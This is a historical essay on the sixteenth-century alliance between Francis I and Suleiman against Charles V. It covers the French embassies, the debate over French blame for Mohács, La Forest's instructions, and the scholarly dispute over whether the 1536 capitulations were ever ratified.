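# The Franco-Ottoman alliance of Francis I and Suleiman against Charles V

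## Why did the king of France turn to the Ottoman sultan?

The Franco-Ottoman alliance joined Francis I, king of France (1515–1547), and Suleiman I, sultan of the Ottoman Empire (1520–1566), against Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor. It grew out of appeals that Francis and his mother sent to Constantinople in 1525, while Charles held Francis prisoner. Over the next two decades it led to French embassies, a shared plan for a war in Italy and, in 1543, a joint siege of Nice.

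Francis sought help from the Ottoman government in Constantinople, which Europeans called the Porte, although many of them thought this a disgrace. They still spoke of Christendom, a community of Europe's Christian states that owed one another solidarity against Muslim powers, and the kings of France bore the title of Most Christian King.

### The three rulers

Francis became king at twenty, and in September 1515 he won the battle of Marignano, which gave him Milan and Genoa. His foreign policy consistently aimed to keep them and, after he lost them, to get them back.

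Charles, who was five years younger than Francis, had inherited the Low Countries, including Flanders and Artois, on France's northern border, and the county of Burgundy (today's Franche-Comté) on its eastern border. He had also inherited the Spanish kingdoms beyond the Pyrenees, and Naples, Sicily and Sardinia in the Mediterranean. In June 1519 the German electors chose him over Francis as emperor, which gave him loose authority over the German lands. His brother Ferdinand ruled Austria. Their dynasty, the Habsburgs, therefore had territory on nearly every land frontier of France. Veinstein, in *Istanbul, carrefour diplomatique*, describes the kingdom as almost entirely encircled. Charles also had claims inside France, since he wanted back the duchy of Burgundy, which his ancestors had lost to the French crown.

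Suleiman came to power in 1520. His father had just conquered Syria and Egypt, and Suleiman turned towards Europe. He took Belgrade, the fortress on the road into Hungary, in 1521. He entered Rhodes on Christmas Day 1522, after the Knights of St John, a crusading order, surrendered the island.

Francis at first offered to fight the Turks. Ursu's *La politique orientale de François Ier (1515-1547)* (1908), based largely on diplomatic correspondence, shows that in 1516 he offered the pope his troops, money and life for a crusade. Much of this was for show. In 1517 he secretly told his envoy at a conference in Cambrai to propose a partition of Italy and a joint conquest of England, and to draw up a separate treaty that mentioned only the Turks, so that other princes would suspect nothing. He did send ships to help Rhodes in 1520, when he no longer had an imperial election to win. But Italy already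 mattered more to him than the crusade, and once war with Charles broke out in 1521, he ordered the next relief squadron to turn against the Spanish fleet.

### Why Poland and Hungary were not enough

By the middle of 1522 Francis had lost Milan and Genoa, and Charles, the pope and Henry VIII of England had allied against him. He needed an ally who could attack the Habsburgs from the east.

Francis next tried what political scientists call balancing, which means joining with others against the strongest or most threatening power instead of siding with it. He looked first to Christian states. Around September 1522 he sent Antonio Rincon, a Castilian who had deserted Charles and would run much of Francis's eastern diplomacy until Habsburg agents murdered him in 1541. On the day Suleiman entered Rhodes, Rincon was in Vilna, telling King Sigismund of Poland that Charles and Ferdinand were plotting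 to ruin Hungary, where Sigismund's young nephew Louis II was king.

Sigismund responded politely. He sent an embassy to Bohemia to loosen its attachment to Austria and opened talks on a marriage between the two royal families, but he had reasons not to go further. His family expected an inheritance in Italy that depended on Charles as king of Naples, and he feared the Turks more than he feared Austria. The envoy he sent to France in 1523 asked Francis to end the war with Charles and save Christendom. Louis of Hungary was no help because he was brother-in-law to both Charles and Ferdinand. The most willing partner was John Zapolya, the governor (voivode) of Transylvania. He told Rincon that he would gladly do anything against the house of Austria, but that his enemies were close and powerful while Francis was far away. He would act when French support was certain.

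By early 1525 the whole effort had won over only some nobles in Bohemia, according to Ursu. Unlike any of these partners, the sultan could field an army on Austria's frontier that would force Charles to pull troops out of Italy.

Francis had begun to deal with Muslim powers before he was desperate. Ursu cites a report that Charles's men caught a French envoy on his way to stir up the Moors. Ursu also cites a complaint Ferdinand made in March 1525 that the French had worked through the pasha of Bosnia and the Frangipani, a family of Croatian nobles, to bring Turkish raiders into his provinces of Carniola and Styria. Both reports come from the Habsburg side, which had every reason to believe such things, and Ferdinand described the damage as small. Still, they suggest that the disaster of 1525 led Francis to make a policy of something he had already tried on a small scale.

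### Pavia and the Treaty of Madrid

On 24 February 1525 Charles's army destroyed the French army outside Pavia, south of Milan, and captured Francis. Charles held him in Spain, where he fell seriously ill. Francis's mother, Louise of Savoy, governed France as regent.

Someone at the French court, perhaps Louise herself, sent an envoy, whose name is now unknown, to Constantinople almost at once. He travelled with twelve companions, some 12,000 ducats and a jewel for the sultan. In Bosnia, the pasha killed the whole party and took the goods. He justified the killings to Suleiman by claiming that the envoy had dared to come without presents. Years later, Suleiman's grand vizier, Ibrahim Pasha, showed a Habsburg envoy a large ruby and boasted that Francis had been wearing it when he was captured.

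A second envoy, John Frangipani, got through. He carried one letter from Louise and another that Francis had written in prison, and he hid the king's letter in the soles of his boots while he crossed Ferdinand's territory. By early December 1525 he was in Constantinople, where he demanded satisfaction for the murders and then asked Suleiman to attack the emperor by land and sea until Charles released the king. He warned that if the sultan refused, Francis would have to come to terms with Charles and would make the emperor master of the world.

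Under the Treaty of Madrid, signed on 14 January 1526, Francis promised to hand over Burgundy, give up his claims to Milan, Genoa, Asti and Naples, and provide Charles with troops for a crusade against the Turks. Two of his sons went to Spain as hostages in his place. He had already drawn up a secret protest against the terms, and once he was back in France he refused to carry them out. The pope, Venice and other Italian states joined him in the League of Cognac against Charles.

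Ursu puts rumours of Ottoman arming first among the pressures that made Charles agree to free Francis, but the dates make it hard to attribute that pressure to Frangipani's mission to Suleiman. Frangipani left Constantinople on 8 February, more than three weeks after the treaty, and needed seven weeks to reach Brescia in northern Italy. Charles may have heard general talk of Turkish preparations, but he cannot have known what Suleiman had answered.

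### What Suleiman promised

Suleiman committed himself to nothing in the famous letter that Frangipani brought back, which gave no date, target or number of men. He told Francis to take heart, since other rulers had been defeated and captured before him. He added that his own ancestors had never stopped making war, and that night and day his horse was saddled and his sabre was at his side.

Suleiman made his promises orally, which Ursu describes as the Porte's habit when it wanted to avoid a written commitment. Accounts of what he said differ. According to Ibrahim, recalling it several years later, the sultan meant to march through Friuli, at the head of the Adriatic, and surprise Charles's forces around Milan while an Ottoman fleet joined the Venetians against Spain. According to a report from Brescia, written on the day Frangipani arrived there, the fleet would go to Apulia in southern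 Italy and the army would come through "Wallachia", which Ursu takes to mean Hungary. Francis therefore had a general assurance of help but no agreed plan to hold Suleiman to if the sultan preferred to go elsewhere.

He did not even keep the letter to himself. In July 1526 Charles's ambassador in Genoa sent his master a copy.

### Did Francis bring about Mohács?

On 29 August 1526 Suleiman's army crushed the Hungarians at Mohács, where King Louis II of Hungary died. Charles soon told the German princes that the sultan had gone to war on Francis's advice. Francis replied that Charles was to blame, but the accusation followed him for the rest of his reign. Ottoman chroniclers lent it support by also naming Francis as the campaign's promoter. One of them, Kemalpashazade, wrote that Suleiman had taken pity on Francis and granted his request.

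According to a Venetian dispatch of 29 December 1525, Francis's envoy, Frangipani, pressed for war on the emperor by land and sea. The dispatch does not mention Hungary. That clears Francis of asking for Louis's destruction, but not of all blame, because an Ottoman army heading for Habsburg lands had to cross Hungary or pass along its edge, and Frangipani, a Croatian nobleman, knew this.

The appeal reached Constantinople about nine months before the battle and well before the army set out in the spring of 1526, early enough to have some influence. But Suleiman had opened the way into Hungary by taking Belgrade in 1521, and if the Brescia report is right, an invasion by that route was already under discussion when Frangipani left in February. The second French message came too late to affect the decision to invade. Frangipani set out again from the French court in July, with thanks and the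 news that Francis was safely home, and found the sultan in the middle of the campaign.

Ibrahim, the main witness, told Ferdinand's envoys in 1530 that Suleiman had assembled his forces to rescue Francis, and that two things then changed the sultan's mind: Louis had kept an Ottoman ambassador waiting and insulted him, and Francis had written to say that he was free. Ursu considers this the only account that deserves attention, which seems generous. By Ursu's own reckoning, Francis's letter arrived when Suleiman was already at war with Louis, so it cannot have been a reason for that war. And in March 1533 Ibrahim gave the Venetian representative a different version, in which Suleiman had undertaken the Hungarian war because of France. Ibrahim liked to tell the Habsburgs how close Francis and Suleiman were, because it kept the Christian kings quarrelling, and his statements are weak evidence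 for either version.

Witzel (1986), in *The Franco-Ottoman Alliance of the 16th Century*, calls Francis's supposed guilt for Mohács a favourite misconception of historians who wanted to judge him morally. On the evidence, this seems about right, although Francis and his mother did ask for an Ottoman attack on the Habsburgs and may have encouraged a sultan who was inclined to march. No evidence shows that they chose Hungary as the target, or that Suleiman would have stayed at home without them.

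France may not have gained from the victory either. Ursu thinks it suited Francis because Louis had represented Habsburg interests in Hungary. But Louis left no heir, and Ferdinand, who had married Louis's sister, took the crown of Bohemia and claimed the Hungarian crown too.

### Secret agents and the road to Belgrade

The accusation did enough harm that Francis stopped writing directly to the sultan for a while. In October 1526 he even proposed to the German princes an alliance against the Turks. Privately, he worked through people who had their own dealings with the Ottoman government, above all Zapolya, whom part of the Hungarian nobility had elected king against Ferdinand.

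Rincon reached Buda in June 1527 and reported that the Hungarians had welcomed him as if he had fallen from the sky. Within months Ferdinand had driven Zapolya out of his capital, and Zapolya turned to Suleiman, who promised in February 1528 to support him in person. That October Zapolya also signed a treaty with Francis, who agreed to pay him 100,000 écus a year to keep fighting Ferdinand until Francis's sons were free. Francis and Suleiman were now backing the same man. In September 1529 Rincon was in Suleiman's camp near Buda as the Ottoman army marched to besiege Vienna.

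Francis, meanwhile, had made peace in the Treaty of Cambrai on 3 August 1529. He kept Burgundy and ransomed his sons, but he gave up Italy once more and deserted Venice. The sultan's ministers at first refused to believe that he had made peace. When Suleiman failed to take Vienna that autumn, the French court ordered processions and bonfires in thanksgiving.

For this policy, Francis needed agents he could disown. Veinstein points out that the early ones were nearly all foreigners who had experience of southern and eastern Europe and had broken with Charles's side: Frangipani the Croat, Rincon the Castilian, Cesare Cantelmo from Naples, Camillo Orsini from elsewhere in Italy, and a merchant from Ragusa (modern Dubrovnik). Some carried credentials for the king of Hungary but none for the sultan. Charles's spies found out about the missions, though Francis tried to hide them even from part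 of his own council. Rincon told a friend in 1532 that the king had forbidden him to say a word to Anne de Montmorency, the Grand Master, or Admiral Chabot, who both wanted peace with the emperor.

The Ottomans had no interest in discretion. In the spring of 1532 Suleiman set out again towards Austria, and Rincon, hurrying to catch him, fell ill at Ragusa. Suleiman sent word that he would wait at Belgrade, and that Rincon should be brought on a litter if he was still sick, or his body brought if he died. When Rincon arrived in early July, the sultan had the guns fired and every tent lit up. On 5 July Suleiman received him with the ceremony he had earlier used for Zapolya, a crowned king. Two envoys of Ferdinand were in the camp on their own business, and Veinstein interprets the display as meant for them.

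What Rincon asked for is less certain than how Suleiman received him. The French said he had come to beg the sultan to spare Christendom, and Ibrahim told Ferdinand's envoys the same. Ursu argues that this was a cover and that Rincon had secret instructions to steer the attack away from Germany and into Italy, where Francis could march in and recover Milan and Genoa. His evidence is hints Rincon dropped in Venice, reports from the pope's paid informer at the French court, and Ibrahim's later statement that the admiral Barbarossa had orders to obey the king of France as he would the sultan. Most of it survives in letters by Charles's diplomats, who expected the worst of Francis. But it fits what Francis had told the Venetian ambassador in May 1531, that a Turkish invasion of Germany would only make the Lutherans and Charles's other opponents side with Charles.

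If that was the request, it came too late. Suleiman had been on the road since April and, by Rincon's account, said that if he turned back, people would think he was retreating out of fear of Charles. He went on into Ferdinand's lands, where the small town of Güns held him up before he turned back. The Germans did rally to the emperor. Charles's admiral, Andrea Doria, took the port of Coron in Greece from the Ottomans. Suleiman's interpreter said in Venice that the sultan now thought Francis had tricked him and that he would not trust Francis again.

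### What each side wanted

In the early 1530s Francis told another Venetian ambassador, Marino Giustiniano, "I cannot deny that I keenly desire to see the Turk very powerful" and ready for war. A strong sultan, he explained, would weaken the emperor, force him to spend heavily and make every other government safer against so great an enemy. He did not wish it for the sultan's own sake, since the sultan was an infidel. The aims he described did not require the two rulers to fight side by side. Francis could benefit from a war on the Danube without sending troops, although he would have much preferred one in Italy.

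Suleiman wanted Hungary. He had put Zapolya back on its throne in 1529, and Ferdinand kept trying to remove him with some backing from Charles. Suleiman's rivalry with Charles was also personal, because the pope crowned Charles emperor in 1530 and Suleiman recognised no Caesar in Europe but himself. Charles's Spain held forts along the North African coast, where the strongest Muslim power was Hayreddin Barbarossa, the corsair who ruled Algiers. Suleiman gave Barbarossa command of the Ottoman navy in 1533, and a friendly France across the Mediterranean would be useful to that fleet. In July of that year, Barbarossa's envoy met Francis at Le Puy, in central France, and brought him freed French captives.

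Keeping Francis and Charles apart was also useful to Suleiman in itself. The Treaty of Madrid had put French troops at the emperor's disposal for a crusade, and Frangipani had played on the sultan's fear of an alliance between them when he warned that Charles could become master of the world.

Prestige also mattered. Veinstein observes that Suleiman treated the relationship from the start as one between a protector and someone under his protection. His ministers enjoyed this. Ibrahim claimed that Francis had apologised for not coming in person to kiss the sultan's feet, saying he had hurt his own foot. Ursu is surely right to call this bragging. The sultan's letters are more reliable evidence. Veinstein's *La diplomatie ottomane en Europe* traces how the French king's title in them rose between 1526 and 1543 from *bey*, a lord, to *kıral*, the ordinary word for a Christian king, and finally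 to *padishah*, Suleiman's own title, while Charles remained "king of the land of Spain".

Witzel goes further than most and reads the whole relationship as a deliberate policy of containment, in which neither power went to war with the Habsburgs after 1525 without first seeking the other's goodwill. This is a persuasive account of their motives, but it makes the two sound better organised than they were in 1532, when Suleiman was ten weeks into his march before he heard Francis's ambassador.

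### What Islamic law allowed

Suleiman claimed to govern by Islamic law, which in principle required a ruler to extend the domain of Islam by war. But the Hanafi school, which the Ottomans followed, allowed more diplomacy than this principle implies.

Before attacking, the ruler had to summon the enemy to convert or to accept Muslim rule and pay tribute. Suleiman sent such a summons to Rhodes, and surprised Christians by keeping the terms he had offered. When conquest was not possible for the moment, the jurists permitted a temporary truce (*sulh*). It could last a few months or a year if the Muslims were strong, and up to ten years, renewable, if they were weak. A truce had to benefit the Muslim community, but sultans applied this rule loosely. In 1533 Suleiman granted Sigismund of Poland a truce for life, which Veinstein explains by their common opposition to the Habsburgs.

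A non-Muslim could also enter Ottoman territory with a safe-conduct (*aman*), which protected him for up to a year under Hanafi rules. The Ottomans extended this personal protection to whole nations through the Capitulations (*ahdname*), sworn grants in which the sultan gave a foreign nation's merchants and consuls stated rights in Ottoman lands.

Francis wanted military help against Charles V. He did not need a truce, because France was not at war with the sultan, and a safe-conduct for merchants would not bring an Ottoman fleet to the waters off Genoa. The Islamic jurists who allowed peace with unbelievers did not allow an alliance with them, and the canon law of the Church had condemned such pacts since the ninth century. Both courts therefore avoided the words "league" and "confederation" and wrote of friendship, affection and good understanding, which had no legal meaning. In Veinstein's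 view, a grant of trading rights became the nearest thing to a treaty of alliance that a sultan could decently give.

The obstacle was real, but it concerned the legal form an alliance could take. In the 1760s Frederick II of Prussia asked the Ottoman government for a formal defensive alliance, and the sultan refused after two meetings of senior jurists. In practice, Frederick was asking for no more than Suleiman had done with France two centuries earlier. Francis never asked for anything so explicit. Jean de La Forest, his first resident ambassador, arrived in Constantinople in 1535 with plans for a joint war but no accepted legal form for putting them in writing.

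## What did the two rulers agree, and was the treaty of 1536 real?

Francis wrote out his proposals to the sultan early in 1535, when the Ottomans held Tunis. By the time Suleiman's ministers discussed them, about a year later, Charles had taken the city back.

Barbarossa had captured Tunis in August 1534 and driven out its ruler, Muley Hassan, who fled to Charles. Barbarossa already held Algiers, and from Tunis he could now threaten nearby Sicily and Sardinia. Bourrilly, in the Revue historique (1901), writes that most observers believed France had asked for the expedition. In October Barbarossa's envoys landed at Marseille, where the city treasurer bought them food. In November they joined the king at Châtellerault and travelled openly with him to Paris.

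While Charles prepared a fleet, he kept Francis talking by sending the count of Nassau to France with promises. In the summer of 1535 he crossed from Sardinia to Africa, took the fort of La Goulette, captured Tunis in July and put Muley Hassan back on the throne. Barbarossa escaped, raided Port Mahon in Minorca and sailed to Constantinople, where the Ottomans feasted him for three days.

The defeat spoiled part of the bargain Francis had in mind. According to Testa's 1864 treaty collection, *Recueil des traités de la Porte ottomane*, Francis had meant to help Barbarossa keep Algiers and Tunis in return for help against Genoa. But the defeat probably made Suleiman more willing to listen, since Charles had beaten the sultan's admiral and might attack Greece next.

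### The merchant truce

The two courts reached their first agreement before either battle for Tunis. In the spring of 1534, Serafin Gučetić, a merchant from Ragusa who worked for Francis, negotiated it secretly with Ibrahim Pasha at Aleppo. Its declared purpose was to make trade and shipping safe. The French called it a "merchant truce", although France and the sultan were not at war. Veinstein takes this hybrid form as a sign of how hard it was to find a respectable way to present an unprecedented understanding.

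Francis published the truce only in January 1535. On 1 February he wrote to the German princes to defend his right to make a truce or peace with the Turk, and he argued that no other method could stop so powerful an enemy without bloodshed. Charles conceded the principle later that month, when he told his ambassador in France that he would not oppose Francis's dealings with the infidel as long as they did not harm Christendom or Charles himself.

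His diplomats correctly suspected that the truce was a cover for something military. In the same weeks Gučetić was at the French court with horses and a gift from Ibrahim, and Francis paid him 500 écus, plus another 500 to go back. Gučetić was probably the French envoy who reached Suleiman on the border of Iraq and Syria on 26 May. Charles's ambassador in Venice believed he had gone to warn the sultan of the emperor's preparations and offer him the use of French ports. Charles's men caught Gučetić in the Adriatic in August, on his way home, and took his letters and a very large turquoise meant for the king. French protests eventually got him released.

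### La Forest's instructions

Unlike the exiles and adventurers who had gone before him, Jean de La Forest was a royal secretary. He came from Auvergne, had studied in Italy, and knew ancient and modern Greek. He belonged to the household of the chancellor, Antoine Duprat, who drafted his instructions. His party included his cousin Charles de Marillac as secretary and the scholar Guillaume Postel, who was to look for Greek manuscripts. The treasury gave him 11,260 livres for 563 days of service to "certain princes and lords" overseas, whom the accounts did not name.

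Duprat wrote two sets of instructions, both dated 11 February 1535. The first concerned Barbarossa, whom La Forest was to visit on the way. Francis intended to march through the duke of Savoy's territory that summer and attack Genoa by land. He asked Barbarossa to attack the Genoese by sea at the same time, starting with Corsica, and to continue until they submitted entirely. In return, Francis would fit out at least fifty ships to supply Barbarossa's fleet. The instructions proposed a joint operation, in which forces of both allies fight in the same place under an agreed plan.

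Under his instructions for Suleiman, La Forest was first to thank the sultan and offer him the king's friendship in everything that did not conflict with Christian law. He was then to propose a universal peace, and Francis claimed he could bring the pope, Venice and the kings of England, Scotland and Portugal into it. Charles could join if, within a fixed time, he handed over Milan, Asti and Genoa, gave up his rights over Flanders and Artois, and left John Zapolya in possession of Hungary. Francis cannot have expected him to accept, but the offer allowed the king to say that he had proposed peace before asking the sultan to go to war.

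If Charles refused, Francis wanted money first. La Forest was to ask for "a million in gold" and explain that the king could not pay for the war alone because he had ransomed his sons, repaired his fortresses, built galleys and kept some 50,000 foot soldiers under arms. If the unit was the écu, this was ten times the yearly subsidy that Francis had promised Zapolya in 1528. Testa quotes an earlier draft letter, from 1526, in which Francis thanked Suleiman for offering him "great treasures" as well as troops, though historians disagree about where he wrote it and whether he sent it. Bourrilly records the request of 1535 but no payment.

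Besides the money, Francis wanted the Ottoman fleet to attack Sicily and Sardinia while he fought Charles on land. La Forest was to name a man whom Barbarossa would install there as king, probably Cesare Imperiale, a Sicilian exile who lived on a French pension and travelled with the embassy. The new king would depend on France but pay the sultan a yearly tribute to compensate him for the money and ships. Francis was mostly asking the Ottomans to fight a separate war against Charles, which would force him to divide his forces and money.

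If Suleiman refused to pay, Duprat wanted La Forest at least to persuade him to open the war by land and sea at a particular time. The instructions do not give the date, which La Forest had evidently received by word of mouth. If the sultan preferred to attack through Hungary, La Forest was to repeat the king's warning that this would unite the Germans behind Charles, and to add that they would not act to save Italy. An attack on Naples, Sicily, Sardinia or Spain would touch Charles "to the quick".

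La Forest's instructions hardly mention trade. According to Bourrilly, it takes up a few lines in the instructions for Barbarossa and none in those for Suleiman. La Forest therefore had detailed orders for a war but, as far as the written text shows, none to negotiate the commercial treaty that made him famous.

The plan went wrong almost at once. La Forest saw Barbarossa, told him what he knew of Charles's preparations and advised him to strengthen his ports, especially La Goulette. On 8 June he reached Constantinople, where he found that Suleiman and Ibrahim were away fighting Persia. The governor of the city received him badly and, by Postel's account, accused him of being a spy. Francis had chosen that summer for the attack on Genoa, but while La Forest waited, Charles took Tunis.

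### The draft of February 1536

Suleiman returned around the end of 1535, and talks followed. The main document from those talks is dated February 1535, which means February 1536 in modern terms, because the French then began their year at Easter. According to its preamble, La Forest and Ibrahim discussed the evils of war and concluded a series of articles on behalf of their masters. The text survives in French, and the version Testa printed includes the Muslim year but leaves the month blank.

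The first article declares peace between the two rulers while both live, in all the lands they hold or may come to hold. Their subjects may travel and trade freely in each other's countries, in any goods that are not prohibited, and pay only the customary duties that Turks pay in the sultan's lands and the French pay in France. A Frenchman who has lived in the Ottoman Empire for less than ten years is exempt from the poll tax on non-Muslims and from forced labour.

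The longest articles deal with courts. The king may keep a *baile*, or resident representative, at Constantinople, Pera (the foreign quarter across the harbour) or elsewhere, as he already kept a consul at Alexandria. These officials judge all civil and criminal cases between French subjects by French law. No Ottoman judge (*cadi*) may hear such a case, even if the merchants ask him to, and any sentence he gives is void. But the Ottoman police must help the baile or consul enforce his decisions.

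The local judge can hear a civil dispute between a Frenchman and a subject of the sultan only if the claimant has a document in the Frenchman's own hand or a certificate from a judge or consul, and only if the Frenchman's interpreter is present. Criminal charges go instead to the Porte or, if the court is away, to the sultan's chief deputy. If a French merchant runs off without paying his debts, his creditor cannot claim the money from his relatives, the consul or the king.

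The draft lets the French practise their own faith. Nobody may count them as Muslims unless they say, freely and without violence, that they wish to convert. This mattered because a foreigner whom a judge held to be a Muslim would have lost his consul's protection. The draft does not make France the guardian of the Christian holy places. Arıkan, in *1536 Kapitülasyonları ve Cumhuriyet İdeolojisi*, points out that France got such rights only in 1604, though later writers dated them to 1536. A summary published in 1791, which Testa reprints, also adds a five per cent customs duty and a right for the English, Catalans and Genoese to sail under the French flag, neither of which is in the 1536 draft.

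Both sides would have given up the most under the article on captives. As soon as both rulers confirmed the treaty, each side would free all of the other's subjects it held as slaves or prisoners, including any who had changed religion. After that, neither side could buy, sell or keep the other's subjects as slaves. A corsair who broke the rule faced punishment and the loss of his goods, and the victim could appeal to two guardians of the peace, Ibrahim for the sultan and Montmorency, the Grand Master of France, for the king.

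The last articles invited the pope and the kings of England and Scotland to join within eight months. Francis and Suleiman were to exchange confirmations within six months and then have the peace proclaimed at Constantinople, Alexandria, Marseille and Narbonne.

### What came from Venice and from Egypt

Veinstein traces the articles directly to the grants that the sultans had made to Venice since the conquest of Constantinople, so La Forest invented little of this. *Baile* was the title of the Venetian representative in the city. The Venetian grant of 1482 let the baile settle his countrymen's disputes by their own customs and required the police officer of Istanbul to assist him. The grant of 1513 freed him from liability for other Venetians' debts and sent lawsuits against him to the sultan's council instead of the local judge.

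In the French draft, La Forest left out the provisions for the baile's term and successor that the Venetians had fought hard to get. In 1454 the sultan allowed the Venetian baile to stay for only a year, which may have reflected the Hanafi limit on a foreigner's safe-conduct. The Venetians secured three years in 1503, and from 1513 the grant also provided for a successor. The baile in the French draft is hardly distinguishable from a consul, and La Forest called himself an ambassador, not a baile. Veinstein suggests that La Forest kept the office modest to avoid committing Francis too deeply or alarming the sultan with an innovation.

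Other articles had a French precedent. In 1528 Suleiman had issued a decree confirming the privileges that French and Catalan merchants at Alexandria had enjoyed under the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt before the Ottomans. The decree protected shipwrecked goods, let merchants leave their property by will, and allowed the consul to judge disputes among them unless there had been bloodshed. The draft of 1536 set out these rights more fully and extended them to the whole empire. French merchants in Egypt therefore had a valid grant whatever happened to La Forest's draft.

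### "Let him stay"

In March 1536 Suleiman had Ibrahim executed. La Forest lost the minister he had been instructed to turn to first, and Francis had reason to wonder whether the friendship would survive.

Suleiman reassured Francis on 5 April, in a letter that acknowledged La Forest's credentials ten months after his arrival. The sultan wrote that his council had heard the ambassador and reported his words, and he confirmed that the friendship would continue. Francis had ordered La Forest to remain in Constantinople, and Suleiman replied, "let him stay". The sultan had not known in advance that the French meant to keep a permanent ambassador there. He accepted the arrangement without setting a term or promising to accept another ambassador. He did not admit La Forest to the audience at which envoys kissed his hand, an honour he had given Rincon in 1532.

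This letter is the firmest Ottoman commitment to come out of the embassy. It gave Francis a permanent channel to the sultan, which Charles did not have.

### Did Suleiman ever grant the capitulations?

Historians long assumed that La Forest and the sultan had signed the text of February 1536. Testa printed it as a treaty in force, and Bourrilly still treated it as one in 1901. The Romanian historian Nicolae Iorga raised the first serious doubts in 1925. According to Arıkan, Iorga noticed that La Forest's instructions did not mention any such agreement, and that the text gave Ibrahim a title, "Charlesquier Sultan", that made no sense. Arıkan convincingly explains the title as a garbled form of *serasker*, commander-in-chief, a rank Ibrahim did hold.

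Gaston Zeller went further in 1955 and called the capitulations a legend. According to Arıkan's summary, he argued that nobody in the sixteenth or seventeenth century left any trace of them, and that the only text was a copy the French ambassador Saint-Priest found in 1777 in the royal library, among the papers of one of La Forest's successors.

This claim is too strong, because Testa had already printed several earlier traces. In September 1539 Rincon, by then ambassador, wrote that he had a copy of the articles which the late La Forest had "made and proposed" while Ibrahim was alive. In June 1580 the ambassador Jacques de Germigny reported that he had searched for a very advantageous capitulation of 1536. He could not find the Turkish original among the embassy's papers, and the sultan's chancellor said he could not find it either. Germigny therefore sent a copy of the translation to Paris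 and asked the king to have the old secretaries' papers searched. In 1596 Henry IV wrote that he had found the capitulations concluded between Francis and Suleiman and was sending a copy to Constantinople.

So the French knew the text throughout the sixteenth century, and nobody forged it in the 1770s. But the earliest witness, Rincon, also provides the best evidence that the treaty never took effect. He was in a position to know, and only three years later he called it "proposed", which would be an odd description of a treaty in force. Veinstein rests much of his case on that word. He concludes that La Forest drafted the articles, perhaps after talks with Ibrahim, and that the sultan never ratified them. Ibrahim's execution, which Veinstein dates to 5 March and Arıkan to 15 March, came within weeks of the draft and may have stopped the process.

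The missing original is weaker evidence against the treaty than it seems. Testa knew of no surviving original for any of the later French grants, and Dipratu (2024), in *The French Capitulation (‘ahdname) of 1604*, says the same of the 1604 grant, which no one doubts. Germigny's failure to find the original in 1580 is stronger evidence, since he was looking only forty-four years later and the Ottoman chancery looked too. But the chancellor may have had reasons not to find a document so generous to the French. Germigny learned from the experience. Dipratu notes that when Germigny obtained a new grant in 1581, he asked for two originals, one for the embassy and one for France.

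The form of the text also fits a draft better than a finished *ahdname*, which was a one-sided grant. The 1536 text is a bargain between equals that gives the king of France duties towards Turkish merchants. All later grants to France up to 1740 were one-sided.

According to the French national library (BnF), Joseph Billioud defended the text's authenticity against Zeller. In 1992 Joseph Matuz presented new evidence from two decrees that Suleiman had sent to the governor and judge of Jerusalem. Both refer to an imperial *ahdname*, which Matuz argued must be the grant of 1536.

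The first decree, from July 1536, orders the officials to protect the friars of Mount Zion in accordance with the *ahdname*. The date would suit his argument, but the Venetian baile had complained on the friars' behalf, and the decree describes them as Venetians. Arıkan connects the decree with the old Mamluk privileges that Suleiman had confirmed in 1528. Venice's own grant seems an even simpler explanation, and neither explanation requires a French treaty.

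The second decree, from the spring of 1549, is harder to dismiss. It followed a petition from the French ambassador about the property of French pilgrims who died in the sultan's lands. The petitioners said that under an *ahdname* a dead man's goods went to whomever he had named in his will, and that treasury officials could not seize them. The draft of 1536 contains a similar rule. Arıkan replies that foreigners had enjoyed this right in Anatolia since the time of the medieval Seljuk sultans, and that Ottoman law codes had spelled it out since the fifteenth century. Under those codes, the judge listed the dead man's goods and kept them safe until an heir came with papers from home. The right's existence in 1549 is therefore not evidence that it came from a treaty of 1536. This does not fully explain why the decree uses the word *ahdname*, but the decree repeats what the petitioners told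 the sultan, and they may have meant the decree of 1528, which contained the same rule for Egypt.

Having rejected Matuz's proof, Arıkan surprisingly accepts his conclusion. He acknowledges that most scholars now think Ibrahim negotiated the text and Suleiman never approved it, but he gives five reasons for believing that the Ottomans applied it:

- The grant of 1569 refers to older agreements that protected French trade.
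- France opened consulates at Tripoli in Syria in 1548 and at Aleppo in 1552, outside the area that the Egyptian privileges covered.
- A French ambassador told the grand vizier in the 1670s that the capitulations had been in force for 137 years.
- Antoine Galland, who worked at the French embassy at the time, also traced them to Suleiman.
- English sources confirm the grant.

The consulates are the best of these, although a sultan could allow a consulate by a separate order. The older agreements mentioned in 1569 could be the truce of 1534 or the decree of 1528. The ambassador was trying to get the privileges renewed, so he had good reason to make them sound old. Galland was repeating what his embassy believed. Arıkan cites a modern history of the Levant Company for the English sources.

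Nobody in the dispute has pointed to the events that would have followed ratification, such as a proclamation at Marseille or Constantinople, or a general release of captives. Marillac did travel to France in the summer of 1536, and Bourrilly guesses that he came to fetch the king's ratification. But Bourrilly also cites letters of February 1537 about a truce with the Turks that had just been renewed for three years. If those letters are right, they count against his view of the treaty, since two rulers who had sworn peace for life would hardly have needed a three-year truce. The truce may have been with Barbarossa alone, however, so the letters don't settle the question.

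On balance, the evidence best fits Veinstein's account, in which La Forest wrote a serious proposal that Ibrahim may well have liked but Suleiman did not swear to. Suleiman's son, Selim II, made the first undisputed grant to France in October 1569. He gave it to Charles IX, twenty-two years after Francis died.

### The military understanding

Even if Suleiman had ratified the draft, it would not have obliged him to fight. No article mentions Charles, a campaign or a subsidy. The only clause about the two rulers' fleets covers meetings at sea. When a fleet meets a ship belonging to the other ruler's subjects, the ship must lower its sails and raise its own ruler's flag, and the fleet must then let it go unharmed and make good any damage. The draft does not contain the rulers' military understanding, very little of which is in writing.

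Testa conceded that no surviving document sets out the terms of the alliance. He still believed that La Forest had concluded a second treaty shortly after the commercial one, under which Suleiman would attack Hungary and Naples while Francis attacked Lombardy. His evidence was a treaty that Francis's son Henry II made with the sultan in 1553. One of its articles referred to a condition La Forest had negotiated, that any town in Italy the Ottoman fleet captured would belong to the sultan and its inhabitants would be his prisoners.

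This was recalled seventeen years later, but it may well be partly true. The condition does not match what Francis wanted in 1535, when he hoped to put his own man on the throne of Sicily and Sardinia. If it is genuine, La Forest gave up a good deal to get the fleet. But the condition covered only how to divide the winnings, not when either ruler would attack or with how many men.

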